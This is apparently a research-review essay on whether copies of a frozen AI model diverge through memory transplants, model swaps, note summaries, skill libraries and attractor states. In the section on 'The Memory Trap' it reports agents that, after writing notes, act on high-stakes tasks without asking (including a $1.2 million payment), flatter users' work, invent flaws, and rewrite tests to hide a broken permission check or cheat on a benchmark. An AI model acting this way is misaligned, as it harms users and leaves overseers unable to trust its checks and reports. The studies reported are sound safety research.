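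| Test | Separate histories make individuals | Copies remain one model with different notes | Only learning in the weights goes deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context reset | The agent loses its character | The agent loses facts and topics | Copies that trained separately still differ |
| Memory transplant | The recipient takes on the donor's character, even in unrelated work | The recipient takes on the donor's facts and topics | A recipient with its own training keeps its own character |
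| Model swap | The old character survives | The new model's character takes over | The new model's character takes over |

If the agents are exact copies with frozen weights, a full reset makes them identical again on any of these views, so it can only show how large the difference was. Transplants and swaps reveal more because another influence on behavior competes with the memory. In a transplant this can be the recipient's own persona prompt, and in a swap it is the new model's way of working.

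There are still no long runs with a proper control. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports a 52-week simulation with long-term memory switched off, in which all the agents stayed alive and healthy. But it has no matched comparison of the agents' behavior with and without memory, so it can't show whether memory made that behavior more diverse.

### An ordinary agent with an authoritarian memory

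The best transplant data come from the simulated society that Alisch and colleagues also ran ten times to study chance. In a separate world, they added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then exchanged parts of the saved agents:

1. They took an ordinary agent from a checkpoint and gave it the authoritarian agent's memory, while it kept its own persona prompt.
2. They also built the reverse combination, the authoritarian persona with the ordinary agent's memory.
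3. Each combined agent did 40 tasks outside the running world, which yielded 105 measures of personality and behavior.
4. From these measures the researchers calculated how far the agent was from the average ordinary agent. On their scale, 0 is that average and 1 is the authoritarian agent at its most distant checkpoint.
5. They averaged the distances over ten checkpoints and repeated the procedure with twenty ordinary agents.

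| Persona | Memory | Distance from the average ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The two unmixed agents were 0.711 apart. Authoritarian memory alone produced 59 percent of that gap and the authoritarian persona alone 53 percent, though Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60 percent. Memory's advantage was small, but it had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, which would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.02).

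The two shares add up to 112 percent. If the effects of persona and memory simply added together, the total would be 100. But the authoritarian agent wrote its own memory, so its persona influenced which events it recorded and how it described them. An agent that receives this memory therefore also gets part of the persona, and adding the authoritarian persona prompt afterwards covers only the remaining 41 percent of the gap.

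Using distances can also push the total above 100 percent. Someone who walks three kilometers east and then four kilometers north ends up five kilometers from the start. The two legs are 60 and 80 percent of that distance, which adds up to 140 percent even though the legs don't overlap. So the percentages do not divide an agent's character into a memory part and a persona part.

This evidence is only indirect for identical copies, because the donor had a different persona from the start. Much of what moved with its memory may have been the persona that the researchers wrote. All twenty pairs also used the same donor, which was about 14 standard deviations from the ordinary agents, so another donor's memory might have had a weaker effect.

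The experiment also happens to include a comparison that is closer to the case of copies. Twenty of the combined agents had the same model and the same authoritarian persona, and differed only in whose memory they carried. Their distances from the average had a standard deviation of 0.075, compared with 0.043 for the twenty agents with different personas and the same authoritarian memory. So whose memory an agent had made more difference than which ordinary persona it had. But the spread of 0.075 is only about a tenth of the gap between an ordinary agent and the authoritarian one. It may understate how different the twenty agents were, since two agents can be equally far from the average in different directions.

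The first checkpoint served as a context reset. All memories were still empty, so exchanging them changed nothing, and each agent's persona determined its position. Alisch and colleagues left this checkpoint out of the averages.

### Restarting agents with exchanged pasts

An agent's answers to a test battery might not reflect how it behaves around other agents. Alisch and colleagues therefore restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state and let it run for another 24 hours. In one restart, every agent kept its own memory. In another, the authoritarian agent had an ordinary agent's memory and conversation history, and in a third, the ordinary agent had the authoritarian agent's. Both agents kept their own persona prompts.

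| Memory and history | Persona | Actions | Reads | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 49 | 52 | 4 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 4 | 9 | 0 |

The agents followed the past they were given rather than their persona. This result is weaker than it looks, because the authoritarian agent had fallen silent before its world ended. The ordinary agent matched it by doing nothing for a day, which many other faults could also cause. The text the agents wrote before each decision is better evidence. In all 45 of its turns, the ordinary agent with the authoritarian past wrote more like the unchanged authoritarian agent than like its own unchanged version. The reverse held for all 43 turns of the authoritarian agent with the ordinary past.

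A second exchange swapped the memories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. Jacquelynn's account, now with Leonard's memory, sent 1,148 messages to other agents, 37 percent of them to Leonard's old partners. In the undisturbed run, it sent 53 messages. Mary, Leonard's regular partner, sent his account 574 messages in the undisturbed run. After the exchange, she sent that account none and sent 30 to the account with Leonard's memory.

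After the transplant, Leonard's old account still followed Mary on the public platform, so the agent that now had Jacquelynn's memory kept receiving Mary's posts. It answered them 272 times in private messages, as Jacquelynn would have done, whereas Leonard had posted publicly. What an agent hears about can therefore depend on its account, which neither a reset nor a transplant changes.

To average over such cases, the researchers scored each restarted agent from 0 (behaves as it would have without the exchange) to 1 (behaves like the donor). They compared four agents that received a donor's memory and history with two that received only a donor's persona.

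| Behavior | Memory and history moved | Persona moved |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing private messages or public posts | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Traits expressed in messages | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Number of posts read | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The persona affected how active an agent was about as much as the past did, but it hardly affected the way the agent did things. These averages are rough because they come from six agents in one world, all running on one model. The test battery exchanged only the notes, but the live restarts moved conversation history along with them. The restarts therefore can't show how much of the effect would remain if an agent received another's notes without its recent conversation.

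A harness fault in a personal assistant allowed the opposite test, in which the history stayed and the persona prompt disappeared. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) investigated the assistant, an agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and was also activated regularly for automated checks. The harness supplied Paul's persona only on the first turn of a session. On later turns, the model received the whole conversation but only the harness's standard instructions.

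In a reconstruction with one to fifteen automated checks, the agent failed to stay in character as Paul in 37 of 40 such sessions when a person then wrote to it, often treating Paul as somebody else. It never failed in sessions that received the persona on every turn. Conversation alone could sometimes keep the agent in character, as it did in all 20 sessions that had a lively exchange with a person in place of the checks. But one automated check was enough to break the persona. The agent became Paul again in all 10 sessions where the prompt was restored.

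Some agents no longer had the prompt when they resumed normal conversation after the user corrected them. When Fraile Navarro then asked whom he was talking to, only 1 of these 18 agents named Paul first, compared with all 17 that still had the prompt. An agent's history thus doesn't always determine which character it adopts. In Alisch's world, agents mostly followed their transplanted past over a persona prompt, but agents with Paul's past often returned to the model's ordinary assistant role.

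### A new model with an old history

Inherited memory has a harder time shaping behavior after a model swap, because the new model brings its own habits. *New Model, Old Habits* measures the result in series of related tasks. In one series, an agent bought six products in separate sessions, and the products had to fit together and stay within a shared budget. The others involved planning trips and searching the web. After about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions, another model took over and read the full record of its predecessor's reasoning and actions.

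The researchers measured dozens of habits, such as how long the search queries were or how often the model checked its work. For each habit, let $h_{\text{old}}$ and $h_{\text{new}}$ be the averages for the old and the new model, each with a history of its own. Let $h_{\text{inherited}}$ be the new model's average after it has taken over the old model's history. The *shift* is the fraction of the gap between the two models that the new one has crossed:

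$$\text{shift} = \frac{h_{\text{inherited}} - h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}}}$$

A shift of 0 means the new model works as it always does, and a shift of 1 means it works like its predecessor. A negative shift means it works less like its predecessor than it usually does.

When shopping with its own history, the small model Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per query, and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. When the small model took over the large one's history, the shift was 0.94, so its queries grew to

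$$3.82 + 0.94 \times (8.18 - 3.82) \approx 7.9 \text{ words}$$

The shift was 0.85 in the other direction, and the large model's queries shrank to about 4.5 words. Similar transfers occurred between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma, which are closer in ability.

Giving each model the other's history changed its success rate as well as its habits. Qwen3.5-4B bought the right product in 12.9 percent of the later sessions with its own history and 47.5 percent with the large model's. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 62.1 to 28.7 percent with the small model's history. Part of the change came from earlier purchases rather than habits, since an agent that inherits the wrong camera will struggle to buy the right lens. When the researchers compared only histories with the same successes and failures, the small model still gained 23.5 percentage points, compared with 34.6 overall.

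*The Handoff Tax* (2026) reports a similar burden when a stronger model takes over a task that a weaker one has begun. The stronger model did better without the full record of the earlier work. With the record, it closed only 47 percent of the quality gap between the two models in a Claude pair, and 36 percent in a GPT pair.

A likely cause is that models imitate what is in their context. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models pay strong attention to their own previous responses and copy them as if they were worked examples. In identical situations, this tendency, which they call *conversational inertia*, was stronger with a longer context. When a model takes over another's history, the other model's responses appear where its own would be, and it apparently copies those.

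A history can therefore give the model that reads it habits that its weights would not produce by themselves. If 27B's record can change how 4B searches, a different record should also be able to change how an identical copy searches. The measured habits are fairly simple, though, and query length is weak evidence about caution or candor.

### What summaries leave out

The habits mostly disappeared when the researchers shortened the history. In one version they removed the old model's written reasoning and kept its actions. In another, Qwen3.5-27B summarized each earlier session, and only the user's requests stayed word for word. The small model's search queries changed as follows:

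| What Qwen3.5-4B received from Qwen3.5-27B | Shift | Words per query |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.94 | 7.9 |
| Actions without reasoning | 0.44 | 5.7 |
| Summaries | −0.17 | 3.1 |

With summaries, the small model bought the right product in 10.7 percent of sessions, slightly less often than with its own history. Summaries of the small model's work harmed the large model's performance less than the full record did.

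One habit remained in travel planning, where the small model still filled in about as many meals as the large one (a shift of 1.03), perhaps because the summaries described finished itineraries that included meals. Summaries also had a side effect in web search, where both models searched more with summaries than either did with its own full history.

Many long-running agents, including Codex and those in the AI Village, keep only condensed records of their older work. If two copies differ only because each imitates its own recent behavior, each summary should make them more alike. A habit can last longer if the agent writes it down as a rule, or if it remains visible in the work, as the payments agent's tests did. This is an inference from swaps between models. The researchers didn't follow copies of one model through repeated summaries, and Qwen3.5-27B wrote all the summaries, so the swaps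 don't show what an agent keeps when it condenses its own past.

An agent's accuracy can depend much more on which model wrote its notes than on which model reads them. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Llama and Qwen models answered questions from free-form notes that one or the other had written. With Qwen's notes, Qwen got 47.2 percent right and Llama 47.5 percent. With Llama's notes, Qwen got 33.9 percent and Llama 37.6 percent. When the models filled in a form with fixed fields, Llama scored about 85 percent and Qwen about 99 percent, no matter which of them had filled it in. An operator who wants copies to stay alike could therefore have them record their notes in fixed fields. However, the form suited these artificial tests and might not hold everything an agent learns in months of varied work.

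### Notes that spread beyond their subject

Summaries of facts may transfer few habits, but notes that agents write for themselves can change behavior more than a full transcript does. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) let agents write such notes in harmless sessions and then tested the agents on other work.

In the first experiment, the agent did one of 20 small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. One note recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Each chore was run with six versions of the user's reply, giving 120 sessions per model.

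In a new session, the note then loaded automatically and the agent received a simulated task with far higher stakes. The agent could discover a good reason to ask the user before going ahead. In one case, an agent sent a payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account. The next table shows how often agents went ahead without asking in everyday matters that have little to do with clearing up old files, such as housing, education and immigration.

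| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The column without memory shows what a context reset would do. When the same model does the same task with an empty notebook, nearly all the recklessness disappears. Adding one short note changes Sonnet 4.6 from an agent that almost always asks to one that usually doesn't.

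Some of the harm arises when the agent writes the note. Language models acting as raters judged 93 percent of 599 notes to be broader than what the user had said. But agents also interpreted narrow notes too broadly when they read them. Notes that gave fairly limited permission still led to unsafe actions in 79 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the broadest notes. Reading a note can therefore be less useful for predicting an agent's behavior than one would expect.

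The second experiment produced opposite biases. Some users described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. Others complained that uncritical feedback had let them down. The agents wrote notes about these users and later judged their work. After the requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55 percent of pairs, up from 21 percent without memory. After the complaints, Opus 4.7 reported flaws in 60 percent of sound arguments, up from about 1 percent. It is surprising that the agents began to invent errors. Their increased strictness is less surprising, since about nine in ten notes from the complaints contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work.

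In the third experiment, agents repaired outdated tests for correct code. They then faced code with a broken safeguard and a correct test that caught it. In one case, a permission check gave unknown users administrator rights, including the right to delete. Across all cases, Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the defect in 82 percent of runs with notes from ten repair sessions and in 3 percent without memory. The new task looked almost exactly like the old one, so this is weaker evidence of a general change than the everyday tasks provide. But the notes also increased cheating on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems that an agent can pass only by cheating. Opus 4.8 cheated in 74 percent of runs with notes and in 29 percent without them.

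The effect did not always grow with experience. Opus 4.8 hid the defect in 7 percent of runs after one repair session, 8 percent after five, 41 percent after ten and 18 percent after fifteen. Each figure is based on only six separately formed notes, so the jump at ten could be due to unlucky wording in a few of them. If so, copies with nearly the same experience could end up with different habits because they worded their notes differently.

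These results seem to conflict with the swaps, in which full histories transferred more of the difference than summaries did. Sonnet 5 hid the defect in only 1 percent of runs when it received transcripts of the ten repairs instead of its notes. However, the transcripts arrived as one quoted block in a message, whereas the models in the swap experiment read their predecessor's actions as part of their own session. A model may imitate actions that look like its own and mostly ignore the same actions in a quotation. The summaries and notes also served different purposes, since the swap summaries told another assistant how far the task had got, while the agents in *The Memory Trap* wrote advice for all their future sessions. A rule in such advice works as an instruction, although agents sometimes ignore condensed lessons. Researchers could test this explanation by having one agent write both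 a progress summary and general advice based on the same session, then loading each into a fresh copy.

Liang and colleagues tested mostly Claude models, on autonomy tasks they had designed to bring out harmful effects, and the note was nearly all the agent had in memory. When the memory file already held about 2,300 characters on unrelated interests, Sonnet 4.6's average rate of unsafe actions fell from 80 to 53 percent, mainly because it wrote fewer general rules. The rules it did write were about as harmful as before. In an agent with thousands of notes, a harmful note might have even less effect, or might never be retrieved.

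### Whether an erasable difference is superficial

How much of an agent's behavior a difference affects, and how long it lasts, are better measures of its depth than how easily it can be deleted. The reset column shows that an operator can undo these differences by deleting a file, so people who think that only learning in the weights goes deep could call them superficial. But an adapter, which stores learning in weights, is just as easy to delete. A note from a coding chore also affected decisions about housing and immigration, which is evidence against the idea that notes add only facts and topics.

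A difference in memory can also last long after it has stopped being useful. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on tools that had changed since they last used them. The outdated experience did harm whether it took the form of conversation, a memory file, retrieved notes or a saved script. Agents succeeded 46 percent of the time with one earlier task in the conversation but only 26 percent with ten, because agents that had used a tool more often relied more on what they remembered. When the experience was still valid, agents succeeded at least 97 percent of the time.

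An operator can easily delete a difference by deleting the agent's whole memory, but removing one bad habit and keeping the rest requires finding all its traces. According to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026), a single item can leave copies in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn and shared memory. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) hid 456 secrets in long conversations and then tried to erase them. Even after a language model picked ten more messages to delete, 39 to 76 percent of the secrets remained recoverable, depending on the system. These secrets were facts about users, and a habit that appears in hundreds of entries could be even harder to remove.

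The tests give less support to the idea that a particular copy becomes an individual. Leonard's contacts and manner went with Leonard's memory into another account, and Mary went along. An operator could load that memory into a hundred accounts at once, and none of them would have a better claim to be Leonard. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) allows for this kind of portability by defining an agent as its identity, memory and code, which can move to a different model or server. This is a practical definition for deciding whether a system has continued properly, and it doesn't address personhood.

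But an agent may not stay the same when its files move to a new model. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three models the same persona and the same three memories of resisting pressure to break rules. The models then had to decide whether to follow rules in twelve regulated fields while somebody urged them not to. With the files, Gemma's compliance rate rose from 91.2 to 97.1 percent, while GLM and DeepSeek hardly changed, at about 94 percent. Gemma went from the least compliant of the three to the most, so the shared persona and memories did not make the models behave alike. All three professed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so an operator would not have noticed the difference just by asking them.

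The researchers wrote these memories themselves, and GLM and DeepSeek already complied so often that they had little room to improve. *The Memory Trap* gives further evidence that models respond differently to their notes. Fable 5 remained cautious with notes that made Sonnet 4.6 reckless, but its notes from users who wanted stricter feedback led it to report flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments. How far two copies can diverge through their memories therefore depends on both the model they share and the kind of notes they keep.

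## Whether accumulated skills make specialization last

Of the notes an agent stores, methods may be the most likely to make it a lasting specialist. A note about one user's tastes matters only when that user comes back, but a method that works makes the agent better at a whole kind of task. Its operator then has a reason to give it more of those tasks, which give it more chances to learn.

### How a skill library works

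According to *SkillBrew* (2026), the Minecraft agent Voyager (2023) introduced growing skill libraries to language-model agents. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, treats Voyager as the standard example. Voyager saves only programs that have worked in the game, each with a description. For each new task, the harness searches the descriptions and gives the model the programs that seem relevant. The model can combine these programs into a new one, which lets it do harder tasks of the same kind.

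Many later systems store text instead of code. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, ReasoningBank, which turns both successful and failed attempts into written lessons. Before each new task, the harness finds the most similar past task and adds that task's lesson to the context. Unlike a program, which does the same thing every time the agent calls it, a written lesson works only if the model follows it.

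### How a small lead grows

In this invented example, copies A and B each solve half of all spreadsheet tasks at first. Every task a copy solves adds one procedure to its library, and every procedure removes a fifth of its remaining failures. With $n$ procedures, a copy's chance of success is

$$p_n = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.8^n$$

| Stored procedures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
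| Tasks solved | 50% | 60% | 68% | 74% | 80% | 84% |

Both copies try one spreadsheet task. A happens to succeed and B fails, so A now solves 60 percent of such tasks and B still solves 50 percent. Suppose the operator sends all further spreadsheet tasks to the copy with the better record. After about six more, A has five procedures and solves 84 percent, a 34-point lead over B that began with one lucky attempt. Meanwhile, B gets the web forms that A has no time for and builds a lead there.

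If the operator divides the spreadsheet tasks evenly instead, A's lead shrinks. By the time A has five procedures, B might have four, with A solving 84 percent of the tasks and B 80 percent. In this example, the library makes both copies better, and they become specialists only because the operator assigns work based on past success. An early lead could matter more where a hard task requires methods learned on easier ones, because the copy that fell behind can't start the hard task.

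Luck can also decide which method an agent keeps using. Xu and colleagues point out that a simple success rate treats a method that worked once in one try like one that worked 97 times in 100. The lucky method even ranks higher, at 100 percent. A more cautious estimate for $s$ successes in $n$ tries is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

which gives 67 percent for the lucky method and 96 percent for the proven one. Xu and colleagues' own system, BEAM, uses a small trained model to estimate both a memory's value for the current task and how uncertain that value is. It then picks memories partly at random, so that those with a short record still get tried. Copies that choose this way should be less likely to lock in whatever happened to work first.

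### Skills that agents write for themselves

The loop works only if the stored procedures help, and often they don't. *SoK* cites a benchmark, SkillsBench, in which skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by an average of 1.3 percentage points compared with no skills. Only one of the five configurations improved. Human-written skills do much better, with a gain of 16.2 points according to *SkillGLoW* (2026). *SoK* suggests that Voyager did well because the game immediately showed whether a program worked. Without such checks, an agent may build up "skill debt", a store of poor procedures that hinder it.

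How an agent organizes its skills also affects its performance. *SkillGLoW* groups tasks that share a way of solving them and keeps one general procedure per group. This raised success by an average of 17.2 points over having no skills, with gains in all 12 runs, and the library was 3.6 times more compact than one with a skill for every task. Keeping everything in a single document or keeping a separate skill for each task helped less.

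Some models do this kind of merging on their own. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly small skill library and used it often, while the much older GPT-4o built a larger one and used it less. *SkillFlow* (2026) gave agents 166 tasks in 20 families, starting them with no skills and letting them revise their libraries as they worked. Most models did not improve steadily, but stronger ones tended to settle on stable workflows and keep refining them.

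A large skill library, or one that differs from another copy's, is therefore weak evidence that an agent has specialized. Two copies of GPT-4o could each collect a hundred different skills and still work alike, because they seldom use any of them.

### When the work changes

A lasting specialist should keep its skill after doing other work. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* with agents that all ran on Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights. Each agent practiced on 100 to 200 tasks in blocks of 50, with one kind of task per block, and was not told when the kind changed. After each block, the researchers tested a frozen copy of the agent on separate tasks of every kind.

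They measured gains and losses separately. For task kind $k$, let $B_k$ be the agent's accuracy at the start, $L_k$ its accuracy right after practicing that kind, and $E_k$ its accuracy at the end of the whole sequence. *Plasticity* is the average gain from practice over the $K$ kinds:

$$P = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (L_k - B_k)$$

*Stability* is zero at best and becomes negative as other work does damage:

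$$S = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (I_k + F_k), \qquad F_k = \max(0,\, L_k - E_k)$$

Here $F_k$ is forgetting, and $I_k$ is interference, the average drop in accuracy from its starting level on a kind of task the agent had not yet practiced.

Besides ReasoningBank, the researchers tested two methods that rewrite the agent itself. GEPA rewrites a section of strategy advice in the agent's instructions. Meta-Harness can edit the instructions, notes, skill files and even the harness's code, but keeps an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current work. On average, agents started at 62 percent accuracy and changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

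| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | −1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | −4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | −2.1 | 1.4 |

The agents improved only slightly overall, and the GEPA agent learned the most but also lost the most. In one sequence, its accuracy on questions about a Formula 1 database rose by 7.5 points. It then practiced on two other databases, and the share of its strategy section devoted to the Formula 1 database fell from 100 to 40 percent. By the end, its accuracy on the Formula 1 questions was 2 points lower than before any practice.

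The agents forgot most when similar tasks called for opposite habits. In one block of tasks, users left out necessary information and the agent had to ask for it. In the next, the requests were complete and the agent was penalized for unnecessary questions. Practice on incomplete requests taught the GEPA agent to ask for the missing information about 30 percent of the time, up from around 5 percent, and its accuracy rose by 15.5 points. After 50 complete requests, it asked on only 11 percent of incomplete ones and had lost 13 of the 15.5 points.

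ReasoningBank doesn't overwrite old lessons, but it had trouble here too. The two kinds of request were worded almost identically, so similarity search could not distinguish them. By the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the complete requests for 52 percent of the incomplete ones, and its gain had fallen from 12.5 points to 4.5. When the kinds of work were clearly different (science experiments, then tool requests, then databases), it retrieved lessons of the right kind once it had any, and it showed no forgetting.

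A ReasoningBank specialist might therefore keep its skill after very different work but lose much of it after similar work that follows different rules. A GEPA specialist is more likely to lose its skill in both cases, though in one sequence of very different tasks it happened to add new advice without deleting the old. An agent that always does the same kind of work avoids this problem. These tests followed single agents, so they measure how well a skill lasts, not how far two copies would diverge.

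*Continual Learning Exam* tests longer professional work with 120 tasks of five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels can draw on earlier files, methods and user preferences. When agents could revise failed work once after feedback, the best combination, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of all levels and completed 23.3 percent of the tasks. The median combination passed the first level in 62.5 percent of tasks and the fifth in 8.3 percent. Allowing this revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

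These results don't show how much accumulated experience helped the agents. The researchers note that measuring this would require a matched comparison in which the harness's memory is erased before each task. The exam also doesn't compare memory with learning in the weights, because the weights were frozen. The choice of harness did make a large difference. With the same six models and feedback, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2 percent of levels on average, while OpenClaw passed 16.8 percent.

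### What agents use from their experience

Even when an agent does better with a library, it may not be using what the library contains. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* by altering stored experience before agents read it, across four memory systems, 13 models and nine sets of tasks. They shuffled the steps in full records of earlier attempts, replaced the records with ones from unrelated tasks, or emptied them. They also corrupted key details in condensed lessons, or replaced the lessons with generic advice or strings of meaningless symbols.

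On most tasks, the agents did much worse when the researchers emptied the records or replaced them with unrelated ones. Changing the lessons usually made little difference, even when the agent had only lessons to use. ReasoningBank provides only lessons, and removing them lowered success on all four groups of website tasks. But the agents did about as well when the researchers put corrupted lessons or meaningless symbols in their place, so having some text there apparently helped, whatever it contained.

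Zhao and colleagues give three reasons:

- Many lessons are too vague to guide a decision.
- Models give more weight to what has just happened in the current task than to the lessons. The researchers traced how strongly each part of the context influenced the output, and the lessons consistently had little influence.
- Models can do some tasks from their training alone. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-32B got 62 percent right with real records and 65 percent with empty ones.

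Larger models performed better but did not use the lessons more faithfully. In the tests with models from 1.7 to 32 billion weights, each model wrote its own lessons, so the larger ones presumably had better lessons.

If agents ignore what their lessons contain, two copies with quite different ReasoningBanks may still work alike. That would support the view that they are one model with different notes. But Chen and colleagues' agents did not ignore everything they retrieved. Lessons from complete requests lowered their scores on incomplete ones by 8 points. A likely explanation is that a model can disregard text that obviously doesn't fit the task but will follow a plausible instruction that is wrong. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

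*The Memory Trap* is further evidence that condensed notes can matter, because a single note about not asking for confirmation made some agents much more reckless. Liang and colleagues measured what agents were willing to do. Zhao and colleagues mostly measured success rates, which could stay the same even if an agent changed how it worked.

Skills stored as code avoid part of the problem, because a program runs as written however little its description influences the model, but the agent still has to decide to call it.

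### A specialist's title and a specialist's method

An agent can also call itself a specialist without having any special method. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tests the two separately. Agents running GPT-4o-mini wrote programs that learned to make predictions from data, such as a star rating for a Yelp review. Some agents got a professional title, some got instructions based on how experts approach such problems, and some got a tool that summarized the data. The table shows F1 scores, a standard measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, for four datasets. The last two columns are for agents without a title.

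| Dataset | No title or help | Title "Data Scientist" | Expert procedure | Data summary tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 40.8 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 64.6 |

The titles "Researcher", "Data Analyst" and "Engineer" made practically no difference, and asking the model to write its own plan first didn't help either. The expert procedure helped a great deal on three of the four datasets, even without a title. Access to more information helped on WiFi, where the agent mainly needed to understand the data, but hurt performance on EU-IT. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a role improves performance when it determines how the agent goes about the work.

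The exact scores may not be reliable, because the researchers ran each configuration only once, on a model that is now old. The agent scored a perfect 100 on Yelp when given the procedure and any of the four titles. Star ratings are hard to predict that well, so the programs may have had access to the answers. The finding that titles didn't help is more convincing, because it holds on every dataset.

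This suggests that a long-running copy's self-description is a poor guide to its skill. A copy may write in its notes that it is the team's database expert, and colleagues may therefore send it database questions, but it will answer them no better unless it also has useful methods or knowledge. An experimenter could test this by deleting the self-description and keeping the skill library, then doing the reverse. However, the procedures in this study came from human expertise, and skills that agents write for themselves are often worse.

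### Copying a library to every agent

Even good skills may not keep a copy distinct, because an operator can give them to every other copy in seconds. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes how developers now package skills as files and collect hundreds or thousands of them in shared registries. Anthropic has published a standard format for skills. If A has spent a month learning to handle spreadsheets, an operator can give B the same procedures before its next task.

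Between different models, copying can go wrong. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MemCollab*, gave two small models memories drawn from their own attempts at practice problems or from those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. The small models then solved new mathematics problems from a test called MATH500:

| Memory | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.2% | 27.4% |
| From its own attempts | 60.0% | 29.2% |
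| From the 32B model's attempts | 50.6% | 18.8% |
| From comparing both models' attempts | 67.0% | 42.4% |

The larger model was much better at these problems, but its memory made both small models worse. Chang and colleagues think such memories mix knowledge of the task with the habits of the model that produced them. But directly copying the larger model's memory raised Llama's score on the programming test HumanEval from 29.3 to 34.1 percent.

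To make memory easier to share, Chang and colleagues had both models attempt the same problem. A language model then compared a better attempt with a worse one and wrote down what to do and what to avoid. A library of these notes also helped the larger model, raising its score from 63.8 to 73.8 percent when it was paired with Qwen2.5-7B.

Copies of one model should have less trouble sharing skills, because they start with the same habits. Memory built from its own attempts took the 7B model from 52.2 to 60.0 percent, and the same memory should help a fresh copy of that model just as much. So a skill library protects a specialist's position least when the other agents are copies of the same model.

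However, pooling everything can make it harder for each copy to retrieve the right lessons. Suppose A has learned to ask about missing information and B to act immediately on complete requests. If the operator merges their libraries and retrieves lessons by similarity, each copy may often get the other's lesson, as happened within Chen and colleagues' single agent. Better labels can reduce this problem. *MemCollab* first narrows the search to the same type of task, which worked better than searching the whole library. Retrieving too many entries also hurt performance, and three worked well.

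With good enough labels, any copy could load A's spreadsheet methods for one task and B's web-form methods for the next, so the operator would not need a permanent specialist in either. Claude Managed Agents already offers this kind of pooling through its "dreaming" process, which draws shared lessons from several agents' sessions.

Copying the library would not give B everything A has built up, such as its regular users or project files. An operator may also keep libraries separate because they contain a client's confidential procedures, or because two teams work by opposite rules. But the skill gap between the copies then lasts only as long as the operator chooses not to share.

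## Whether long-running agents drift back to the model's defaults

Differences between copies could fade even if an operator never shares anything between them, because the copies have the same weights. If those weights pull every long interaction toward the same topics and manner, an agent's separate history may only delay its return to them. The best-known sign of such a pull came from copies that talked to each other.

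### Two copies of Claude left to talk

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports on the model's behavior in tests. In one test, researchers connected two copies of the model and let them talk about anything. In 90 to 100 percent of these conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and wrote in a spiritual or poetic style. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (2,725 spiral emoji in one conversation) or nearly empty messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in all 200 transcripts, 96 times per transcript on average.

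Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An *attractor state* is a pattern that long interactions settle into from many different starting points. Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way, and the pattern also appeared in conversations that began on other topics. In automated safety tests, where Claude had a specific task or role, about 13 percent of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. In one test, Claude began by listing darknet servers for an auditor trying to elicit dangerous behavior, and ended with Buddhist phrases about a gateless gate.

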